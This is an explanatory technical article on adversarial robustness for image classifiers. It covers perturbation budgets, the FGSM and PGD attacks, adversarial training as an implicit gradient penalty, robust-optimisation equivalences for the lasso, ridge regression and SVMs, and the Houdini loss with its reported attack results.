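# Regularisation terms for adversarial robustness

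## Adversarial accuracy and what a regularisation term adds to the loss

Regularisation terms for adversarial robustness are penalties that developers add to a neural network's training loss to keep its predictions correct when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to the input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. By 2014 researchers had found that a network with excellent test accuracy could mislabel a photograph after changes too slight for a person to notice, and that different networks often made the same mistake on the same altered picture. The penalties are meant to remove this weakness during training. They are not used afterwards, and they add no separate filter or detector.

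### Scores, probabilities and loss

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one number for each class it knows. These raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, can take any value, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

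Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bird become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual measure of how wrong the network is on an image is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the image shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a bird. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the average of L over the training images.

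An attacker can use the same loss L, but with the weights held fixed, to compute how L changes with the pixels rather than with the weights, as in training. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training performs at every step.

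### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced the best-known one in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by changing each pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which made the image network GoogLeNet label it a gibbon.

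Their explanation for why such small changes are enough is that an image has many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and an attacker can change each of the n inputs by ε. Changing each input in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.05 and ε = 8/255 the score rises by about 4.8, far more than the lead of 1 that the cat had over the dog above. Random noise of the same size per pixel mostly cancels out, and with equal weights it would typically shift the score by only about 0.09. High accuracy under random noise is therefore weak evidence of high accuracy under attack.

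The stated limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it depends on how one measures the size of a change δ. Two measures dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. At ε = 8/255 a pixel value stored as 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and the attacker may do this to every pixel at once.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squares. The attacker can spread this budget thinly or spend it in one place.

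In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, at the customary budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, so accuracy under one does not determine accuracy under the other. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, well over 0.5, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single value by half its range, far more than 8/255.

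These numbers are partly conventional. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned from the precision of the data: an image with 8 bits per pixel discards anything finer than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that. The customary 8/255 is eight such steps, and is justified more loosely on the grounds that people still see the same picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier can be robust to changes that large.

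A threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual division into white-box and black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and weights, and so can compute the input gradient exactly, whereas a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. One common black-box method is to train a substitute network, attack it, and hope the altered images also fool the target.

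### Two attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the full ε, upward where the loss gradient is positive and downward where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the input, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget would increase it more. The step is also exact for logistic regression. Deep networks are nonlinear, so FGSM only approximates the worst-case change for them, but the approximation is often sufficient. On the MNIST handwritten digits, one step at ε = 0.25 caused an undefended network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

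Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step has left it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack called PGD-7, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, starting from a random point inside the budget.

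### Counting what survives

Suppose a network correctly classifies 850 of the 1,000 images in a test set, so its clean accuracy is 85%. An attacker then perturbs each image within the budget, and the network still classifies 500 correctly. Its adversarial accuracy, which many papers call robust accuracy, is 50%. This is a share of all 1,000 images, so the failures include the 150 that the network got wrong without any attack as well as the 350 that the attack caused. Dividing those 350 by the 850 originally classified correctly gives 41%, which is one way of stating an attack success rate and is easily confused with adversarial accuracy.

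The 50% means little until one knows which attack produced it. Mądry and colleagues put a single trained CIFAR-10 network through a range of attacks, all at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Share of test images still correct |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD-7, black-box, using a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD-7, black-box, using a separate copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
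| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, white-box | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, but its accuracy ranges from 86% down to 45.8%. The lowest figure is the most honest one to quote, and a stronger attack might reduce it further. Accuracy also varies by attack in newer work. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one defended network at 56.96% under FGSM, 49.12% under PGD-20 and 44.28% under AutoAttack. Each figure is an upper limit on the true share of images with no adversarial example inside the budget, because another attack may succeed on an image where this one failed.

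Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make adversarial accuracy figures comparable. It is a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and a model fails on an image if any one of them succeeds. When they ran it on 49 published models, 13 had an accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the one originally reported.

Some of those failures come from gradient masking, where gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) lists it among the most common reasons a defence looks effective but is later broken.

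Adversarial accuracy depends on the perturbation budget ε as much as on the attack. In *SDM* (2026), the same attack on the same kind of defence succeeded 31.81% of the time at 4/255, 57.28% at 8/255 and 92.93% at 16/255. Adversarial accuracy at one ε is therefore one point on a curve that falls as the budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls this the robustness–perturbation curve. The curves of two models can cross, so the model that is more robust at 8/255 may be less robust at 10/255. Even so, 12 of the 22 conference papers surveyed in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gave results for only one budget.

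*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench, all evaluated with AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞. On average they reach 87.49% clean and 53.44% adversarial accuracy, and the most robust of them reaches 93.6% and 75.28%. Defended models average 7.6 points lower clean accuracy than undefended networks of the same or similar architecture. The average gap to the best undefended classifier, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, is 12 points, but this overstates how much defence reduces clean accuracy.

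### Adding a penalty

Cross-entropy depends on the network's output at the training images themselves. Nothing in it refers to the images a short distance away, which is where the attacker works. A regularisation term puts something about those neighbours, or about the network's general sensitivity, into the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · R(θ, x, y)

R is the penalty, a number that is large when the network has the unwanted property. The weight λ sets how much R counts relative to the ordinary loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the network with the lowest total loss may be one that gives the same output for every image. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, that network's clean and adversarial accuracy would both be 10%. Because R can reach its minimum in a useless network, a fall in R during training is weak evidence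 on its own that the network is improving.

The most familiar regularisation term is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights to stop a network from fitting accidental patterns in the training set. The term contains neither the input x nor any change to x, and it is only loosely linked with robustness. For example, if a toy network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, weights of 1 and 1 receive the same penalty as weights of 1.4 and 0.2, because the squares sum to 2 in both cases. Yet a small change in the input reaches the output at full size with the first pair and at 28% of its size with the second. A penalty aimed at input changes would act directly on how much the network scales them.

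Goodfellow and colleagues tried a closely related penalty, L1 weight decay, which penalises the absolute sizes of the weights. On MNIST they had trained successfully on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, but L1 decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients did no harm but brought no benefit. They interpreted this as a sign that weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because it treats each class score as if the attacker could change it independently, when the same perturbation affects all of them. The experiment was small, used an easy dataset and measured benefit by accuracy on ordinary digits, but the argument does not depend on MNIST.

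In practice, the two kinds of term are used together. Gonçalves and colleagues train with ordinary weight decay and add two further terms, with weights of 1 and 5, to a loss that already uses perturbed images. One of these terms is smaller when the logits for a clean image and its attacked version point in the same direction. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.28% to 47.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.04% to 84.37%. They also added a new module to the network, so the three-point gain under AutoAttack can't be attributed to the penalties alone.

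There are four kinds of robustness penalty. A penalty on the input gradient grows with the size of ∇ₓL, so it favours networks whose loss rises slowly whichever way the attacker perturbs the input. A curvature penalty grows with how quickly that gradient changes nearby, because the loss can have a gentle slope at x and still rise sharply a short distance away. A disagreement penalty grows with the difference between the network's predictions on an image and on a perturbed copy. The last kind limits how much each layer can amplify a change passing through it.

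A developer building a defence first chooses the threat model, meaning the norm, ε and the attacker's knowledge. This choice affects accuracy even before the developer adds a penalty. In *SORA* (2026), networks trained on single-step attacks with a budget of 4/255 had a clean accuracy of 87.40%, against 61.20% for those trained with a budget of 16/255. The developer then chooses a penalty, which should measure sensitivity to the changes that the threat model allows, and sets λ high enough to alter the network but low enough to leave it accurate. Finally, the developer tests the network on images it has never seen, using attacks stronger than any used in training.

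## Training on worst-case inputs and why it acts as a penalty

In adversarial training, a developer perturbs each training image as an attacker would, keeps its correct label, and fits the weights to the perturbed image. The loss has no separate term R, but for small budgets it acts almost like a penalty on the input gradient. The norm that limits the attacker determines which norm of the gradient the penalty uses.

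### The min-max objective

The mathematics comes from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that remain good when the data behind them are slightly wrong. It collects the possible errors in an uncertainty set, without assigning them probabilities, and picks the decision with the best worst-case outcome over that set.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied this to neural networks. They give each training image x_i its own uncertainty set U_i, typically all images within ε of x_i in some norm, and look for the weights θ that solve

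min over θ of Σ_i [ max over x̃_i in U_i of L(θ, x̃_i, y_i) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed version of the image with the highest loss, and the developer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep even that loss low. Mądry and colleagues stress that a low value of this objective amounts to a guarantee. If the cross-entropy loss stays below 0.69 everywhere in U_i, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no allowed change can alter the predicted label.

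The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which is intractable for a deep network. Shaham and colleagues therefore replace the loss around each image with its linear approximation and take a single step. Their Algorithm 1 repeats four operations until the weights settle:

1. Take a mini-batch, a small group of training images, and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run each image forward and backward through the network to obtain the input gradient, g = ∇ₓL.
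3. Move each image one step in the direction that raises the linear approximation most within its uncertainty set.
4. Run the perturbed images forward and backward, and take one descent step on the weights.

This procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training because each update needs two forward and backward passes instead of one. The weights are updated only on perturbed images. The perturbations are computed from the current weights, so they change as the network does, whereas a fixed set of adversarial examples would soon be out of date.

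The ascent step in operation 3 depends on the norm:

- For an ℓ∞ set, δ = ε · sign(g), which is exactly the FGSM step.
- For an ℓ2 set, δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. The change points along the gradient and has length ε.
- For an ℓ1 set, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the whole budget goes to the one pixel value with the largest gradient entry. Shaham and colleagues found MNIST digits that their undefended network misread after a step of this kind had changed a single pixel.

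### From the worst case to a gradient penalty

The worst-case loss always splits into two parts:

max L(x + δ) = L(x) + [ max L(x + δ) − L(x) ]

The bracketed term is the most an attacker can add to the loss. It can't be negative, because leaving the image alone is one of the attacker's options. Worst-case training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty R with λ = 1, where R is the loss a perfect attack would add.

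A first-order expansion gives R a usable form. For small δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

and g · δ is the sum of the products g_i δ_i. Under an ℓ∞ limit each δ_i can be anything between −ε and ε, so each product is at most ε|g_i| and the sum is at most ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 limit the product is largest when δ points along g, which gives ε‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit the best use of the budget is the largest gradient entry, and the gain is ε times that entry's absolute value, or ε‖g‖_∞. All three are cases of one rule. If the attacker's limit is ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, then

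max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

where 1/∞ counts as zero. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state this as a lemma. The attack budget has become the weight of the penalty. A developer can also add this term to the loss explicitly, and Houdini, a loss for generating attacks that Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, rests on the same expansion.

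The shape of the uncertainty set matters as much as its size. Shaham and colleagues consider restricting the set to perturbations along the surface on which natural images are assumed to lie. The step then follows the part of the gradient along this surface, and the implied penalty applies only to that part. This closely resembles the manifold tangent classifier, an earlier method that penalised a network's sensitivity only in those directions.

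One detail of Algorithm 1 looks like a flaw. The weight update treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that training with FGSM cannot anticipate how the attacker will react to new weights, because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined. They tried smooth perturbations, which avoid the problem, and the regularising effect was weaker. To first order, in fact, treating δ as constant loses nothing. With δ fixed at ε · sign(g), the gradient of L(x + δ) with respect to the weights is approximately

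∇_θ L(x) + ε · Σ_i sign(g_i) · ∇_θ g_i

and this is also the gradient of L(x) + ε‖g‖₁. The second run through the network delivers the effect of the penalty without anyone having to differentiate a gradient.

### A worked example

A linear classifier for two labels, +1 and −1, can be trained with the logistic loss L = log(1 + exp(−y · w·x)). If w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1, the score w·x is 1, so the classifier is right and the loss is 0.313.

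The input gradient is −0.269 · w, or (−0.538, 0.269). The factor 0.269 is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. At ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, the attacker lowers the first input by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1. The absolute gradient entries sum to 0.807, so the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss is 0.313 + 0.1 × 0.807 = 0.394. The actual score at (0.9, 1.1) is 0.7, and the actual loss is 0.403. No other point in the set is worse, because FGSM is exact for logistic regression. The other two norms give smaller increases at the same ε:

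| Limit (ε = 0.1) | Worst change δ | Gradient norm in the penalty | First-order worst case | True worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.538 | 0.367 | 0.371 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.089, 0.045) | 0.601 | 0.373 | 0.378 |
| ℓ∞ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.807 | 0.394 | 0.403 |

The estimate is too low in every row because the logistic loss curves upward, and the error grows with ε. For ℓ∞, the penalty accounts for 90% of the true increase at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.5, where the attacker changes the predicted label, the estimate is 0.717 and the true value is 0.974, so the penalty accounts for only 61% of the increase.

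The example also shows how this penalty differs from weight decay. On an image that the same classifier scores at 5 instead of 1, the gradient factor drops from 0.269 to 0.007 and the penalty from 0.081 to 0.002. An L1 weight penalty with coefficient 0.1 would stay at 0.3 for both images. Goodfellow and colleagues note more generally that the penalty from worst-case training, unlike weight decay, can fade once the model is confidently right. They add that this is not guaranteed, since adversarial training will only worsen the fit of a model too simple for its data.

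Real networks are far from linear, so whether the approximation is good enough for them has to be tested. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with gradient penalties, single-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD, and varied the strength of each. The curves for each penalty and its matching attack nearly coincided, and all the methods gave similar accuracy at a given level of vulnerability. Penalties on the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were also close to interchangeable after rescaling, since the two norms rose and fell together in these networks. But the attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the customary 8/255. The experiment therefore supports the first-order account for very small budgets but does not settle whether it holds for larger ones.

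### Goodfellow's mixed loss

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples a year before Shaham and colleagues, with a loss that mixes clean and perturbed images:

L_mix = α · L(x) + (1 − α) · L(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL))

They used α = 0.5 throughout and did not search for a better value. Shaham and colleagues treat this loss as a variant of their own method with an ℓ∞ uncertainty set. Their Algorithm 1 corresponds to α = 0, with no clean images in the update. Expanding the second term as before gives

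L_mix ≈ L(x) + (1 − α) · ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

so at α = 0.5 the mixture is a gradient penalty of weight ε/2, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove. In the worked example it comes to 0.358, and the penalty form to 0.354. The mixing weight α therefore does the job of λ. Halving the share of perturbed images has about the same effect as halving the budget, as long as the budget is small.

On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the mixed loss cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise limited to the same ε per pixel. These networks still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples when the noise on each pixel was either +ε or −ε, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly between those values, so the benefit came from the direction of the perturbation.

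They also found that adversarial examples made against the original, undefended network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, which is more often than examples made against the trained network itself. This is less reassuring, because an attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who borrows examples from another. When borrowed examples work better, the local gradient has probably become a poor guide to the loss further away. The difference here is under two percentage points, but later work suggested the same problem. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, researchers once believed that this kind of adversarial training withstood white-box attacks, but others soon showed that it relied on gradient masking.

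### Linear models in which the equivalence is exact

Shaham and colleagues motivate their method with three older results in which a worst-case problem and a penalised problem have exactly the same solution. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey they draw on, discusses all three.

Two concern linear regression, which predicts targets b from a data matrix A with one row per sample and one column per feature. The lasso fits coefficients β under a penalty on their absolute values, which sets many of them to zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, let an adversary shift each column i of A by a vector of length at most c_i, and prove that the largest possible residual is

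‖b − Aβ‖₂ + Σ_i c_i |β_i|

By the triangle inequality, the residual's length can grow by at most the sum of each column's limit times the absolute value of its coefficient. The adversary reaches this maximum by shifting every column along the direction of the existing residual. If the residual has length 3, the coefficients are 2 and −1, and both limits are 0.1, the worst-case length is 3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.3. With equal limits, the penalty is the same as the lasso's. The lasso normally squares the residual, but this changes only the penalty weight that produces a given solution. The equivalence also explains why the lasso drops features, because a coefficient is nonzero only if its feature remains relevant under every allowed disturbance. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) includes the theorem in its treatment of the lasso.

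Ridge regression instead penalises the Euclidean length of β. It corresponds to an adversary with one budget γ for changes to the whole matrix, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes). The worst-case residual is then ‖b − Aβ‖₂ + γ‖β‖₂, with the same qualification about squaring.

The third result covers support vector machines, linear classifiers that use the hinge loss max(1 − y(w·x + b), 0), where b is now a constant added to the score. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) considers an adversary with a total budget c to divide among all training samples. If no straight boundary separates the two classes, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary hinge loss plus c‖w‖. This is because some sample is always on the wrong side of the boundary, and using the whole budget on that sample raises the loss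 by exactly c‖w‖. If the classes are separable, the adversary may have to use part of the budget to move a sample up to the margin before its loss starts to rise, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

These theorems do not carry over directly to image classifiers, partly because the classifiers are nonlinear and partly because the limits on the adversary differ. In all three theorems, the adversary disturbs the training data as a whole, within limits that apply to a feature column, to the matrix or to the sum over samples. An attacker on a deployed classifier has a separate budget for each image, as does the adversary in the min-max objective of Shaham and colleagues. Xu and colleagues reject per-sample budgets as too conservative for their purpose, because with m samples, covering the shared budget c that way could require a penalty coefficient as large as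 mc. This objection is fair for noise, which is unlikely to disturb every sample in the worst direction at once, but weaker for an attacker, who can do so deliberately.

### What Shaham and colleagues measured

Shaham and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on MNIST, with a small convolutional network, and on CIFAR-10, with a variant of the VGG architecture. For each dataset, they first trained a baseline network, attacked its correctly classified test images with one step in each of the three norms, and stored the attacked images that it misclassified (1,203 for MNIST and 1,712 for CIFAR-10). They then retrained each network with Algorithm 1, once per norm.

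| Training | MNIST test set | Stored MNIST examples | CIFAR-10 test set | Stored CIFAR-10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| Algorithm 1, ℓ1 | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
| Algorithm 1, ℓ2 | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| Algorithm 1, ℓ∞ | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Training with ℓ∞ steps gave the best result in every column. Clean accuracy rose slightly, by 24 images in 10,000 on MNIST and 57 on CIFAR-10, which Shaham and colleagues interpreted as a regularising effect. It rose for all six retrained networks, consistent with what Goodfellow and colleagues saw, but with only one figure per network, it is hard to say how much of the gain would remain if the experiment were repeated.

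The figures for the stored examples are much weaker evidence than they look. The baseline scores 0% because the collection contains only images it misclassified. More importantly, the perturbations were computed against the baseline network, so testing a retrained network on them measures whether old attacks still transfer to it. That is a black-box test with a single attempt per image, and an attacker with access to the new weights would compute new perturbations.

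Shaham and colleagues generated new adversarial examples from each retrained network's own gradient, at a range of budgets, and the retrained networks were clearly more accurate on them than the baselines. But they used only FGSM, the same single-step attack that the ℓ∞ networks had trained on. Mądry and colleagues single out one result, 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That budget is large enough to turn every image the same grey, so with ten classes of about equal size, no network's true adversarial accuracy can be much above 10%, and most of the 70% must be due to a weak attack.

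Experiments by Mądry and colleagues show how misleading such tests can be. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples at 8/255. It classified 56.5% of images correctly when the PGD perturbations were computed on an ordinarily trained network, which is not far from the scores in the table above, but 0.0% when they were computed on its own weights. Nobody in these papers ran PGD on Shaham and colleagues' networks. Those networks may have done better, since Mądry and colleagues also found that at smaller budgets FGSM comes close to what PGD finds and is a reasonable attack to train on. The 2015 experiments establish resistance only to single-step attacks.

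### Replacing the single step with PGD

Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective but changed how they approximated the inner maximum. Their CIFAR-10 training runs a seven-step attack, PGD-7, on each image instead of taking one step of size ε, then uses the resulting image to update the weights, as in Algorithm 1. Each update takes eight forward and backward passes, compared with two for Shaham and colleagues and one for ordinary training.

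| Training of the large CIFAR-10 network | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD-20, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD-7 examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

In the middle row, the FGSM-trained network is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. A single step produces a narrow family of perturbations, and because the attacker computes them from the correct label, their pattern can reveal the label, and the network learns to recognise that pattern. Researchers call this label leaking. They later gave the name catastrophic overfitting to a sudden collapse of multi-step accuracy during single-step training. The first-order penalty uses the gradient at the clean image, which no longer indicates how much the loss can rise within the budget. PGD computes the gradient at several points along the way, so it also detects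 increases that the first-order term misses.

The method depends on seven steps of PGD coming close enough to the true maximum, since training against a weak attack makes the worst-case loss look lower than it is. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse points than PGD does. They also drew on Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation. It implies that at a true maximiser of the inner problem, the ordinary weight gradient, computed with the perturbation held constant, can be used to lower the worst-case loss. Networks with the usual activation functions do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and PGD finds only local maxima, but the loss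 on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

The conjecture has roughly held up. On the network that Gonçalves and colleagues tested in 2026, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only about 5 points more than PGD-20 did.

Clean accuracy fell, whereas Shaham and colleagues had seen it rise. The large network lost 7.9 points relative to ordinary training, and a narrower version lost 13.3, dropping from 92.7% to 79.4%. The stronger attack accounts for only part of this. Training on FGSM examples at the same budget already lowered the large network's clean accuracy by 4.9 points, so much of the loss probably comes from the size of the perturbations. Although a light penalty can help a network generalise, a heavy one forces it to give up features useful on clean images.

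Network size also mattered. Under PGD training, some small networks that could learn the ordinary task well assigned every image to the same class, a useless minimum that any strong penalty risks producing. Keeping a whole neighbourhood of each image on the correct side of the boundary requires a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone.

PGD training worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.3, the trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and still classified 89.3% of test images correctly under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Part of the reason is peculiar to MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer, they found only 3 of its 32 filters in use, each of which cut off pixel values below a threshold and so removed small changes to dark pixels. But when they built such features into networks by hand,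 without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. Pixel values in photographs are not split between black and white in this way, so the CIFAR-10 figures are the better guide.

### PGD training since 2017

PGD training remains a baseline for later methods. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) compares his own training algorithm with PGD at different numbers of ascent steps. One chapter argues for recasting adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game, in which the attacker and the developer optimise different quantities. The min-max objective is open to this criticism because its attacker raises the cross-entropy loss, whereas adversarial accuracy depends only on whether the label is correct, and the loss can rise without the label becoming wrong. In the worked example above, the worst change at ε = 0.1 raises the loss by more than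 a quarter but leaves the label correct.

Cost keeps the single step in use as well, for example in the *SORA* experiments of 2026.

Scores have risen considerably since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, while Mądry and colleagues' large network reached 45.8% under PGD-20, a weaker attack. The models differ in much more than the attack used in training, so this gap does not measure progress in adversarial training itself. Explicit penalties have not replaced adversarial training. Gonçalves and colleagues, for example, added theirs to a loss that already used perturbed images.

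## The Houdini loss and whether it can be used in training

In adversarial training, the attacker and the developer both use cross-entropy as a proxy for the errors that users care about. Researchers call the measure of those errors the task loss, and it often has no usable gradient. *Houdini* (Cisse, Adi and colleagues, 2017) proposed a differentiable loss that stays close to the task loss. The loss was designed for attacks, and whether it would also help in training is an open question.

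### Errors that have no gradient

For an image classifier, the task loss is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong. Other tasks have more elaborate measures:

- Word error rate, for speech recognition, counts the substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the output from the correct transcript, and divides by the length of that transcript. Hearing "the cat sat down" as "the cat sat town" gives 25%.
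- The percentage of correct keypoints, for pose estimation, is the share of a person's joints that the network places close enough to their true position in a photograph. The usual tolerance is half the size of the person's head.
- Intersection over union (IoU), for semantic segmentation, measures how well a network labels every pixel of an image. For one class, it divides the pixels that correctly received the label by all pixels that have it in the prediction, in the truth or in both. The mean over classes is the mIoU.

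All of these are based on counts. A tiny change in the network's scores usually doesn't change a count, so the gradient is zero. Where the count does change, it jumps, so the gradient is undefined.

Developers therefore train on a differentiable surrogate loss in place of the task loss. Speech networks commonly use the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, pose networks the squared error of a heatmap for each joint, and segmentation networks the cross-entropy of each pixel. Attackers had used the same surrogates. In ordinary classification, theory links low surrogate loss to a low error rate, but Cisse and colleagues point out that no such guarantee is known for the surrogates in these other tasks. For instance, an attacker could raise a heatmap's squared error by blurring it without moving its peak, and the network would still place the joint correctly.

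Earlier methods could optimise a task loss more directly, but they needed a lot of computation. *Training Deep Neural Networks via Direct Loss Minimization* (2015) extended one of them to deep networks. This method adds the task loss to the scores and searches a second time for the best-scoring output, which is hard when the task loss doesn't split into separate parts. Another method, the probit loss, averages the task loss over many copies of the network with random noise in their weights. According to Cisse and colleagues, a stable gradient requires hundreds to thousands of copies.

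### How Houdini is defined

Let g(x, t) be the score that the network gives to a possible output t (a score here, not the input gradient that g denoted earlier). The correct output is y, the network's prediction is ŷ, and ℓ(ŷ, y) is the task loss. Houdini is

P[δg < γ] · ℓ(ŷ, y), with δg = g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The first factor is a smooth function of the scores. It approaches 1 as the wrong output pulls ahead of the correct one, and 0 as the correct output pulls ahead. The second factor is a fixed number once ŷ is known, so nobody has to differentiate it.

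The gradient has only two nonzero entries. With respect to the correct output's score it is

−(1/√(2π)) · exp(−δg²/2) · ℓ(ŷ, y)

and with respect to the score of ŷ it is the same number with a plus sign. If the task loss is 1 and the wrong output leads by one point (δg = −1), Houdini is 0.841 and each entry has size 0.242. If the correct output leads by two points (δg = 2), Houdini is 0.023 and the size is 0.054. Backpropagation turns the two entries into an input gradient in a single pass, and the attacker can then take FGSM or PGD steps as usual.

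Because a probability is at most 1, Houdini never exceeds the task loss of ŷ, and it approaches that loss as ŷ's lead in score grows. It is also never less than half that loss, because the prediction ŷ has the highest score by definition, so δg is never positive and the probability is at least one half.

If the network is right at the start of an attack, ŷ equals y, so the task loss, Houdini and its gradient are all zero. The attacker therefore has to replace ŷ with a rival output, which is how δg can be positive. Cisse and colleagues suggest the output with the second-highest score. In their pose experiments, the rival was the best-scoring location outside the tolerance, and in their speech experiments it was always the phrase "forty two".

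### What the attacks achieved

For pose estimation, Cisse and colleagues attacked a leading model of the time on 3,000 photographs. The model placed 89.4% of joints correctly on the unchanged images. After 100 attack steps, that share fell to 0.57% with Houdini and 24.12% with the squared error.

Cisse and colleagues also measured how large a change each attack needed, using the root mean square change per pixel, which they call perceptibility. The pose figures below come from an earlier version of their paper. The segmentation figures, for a network that labels street scenes, are in both versions. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong output. The final stage is where the attack stopped improving or reached 300 steps.

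| Attack and stage | Usual loss | Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Pose, untargeted, 50% of joints correct | 0.0048 | 0.0037 |
| Pose, untargeted, final | 0.0093 | 0.0048 |
| Pose, targeted, 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Pose, targeted, final | 0.0089 | 0.0079 |
| Segmentation, untargeted, mIoU halved | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
| Segmentation, untargeted, final | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
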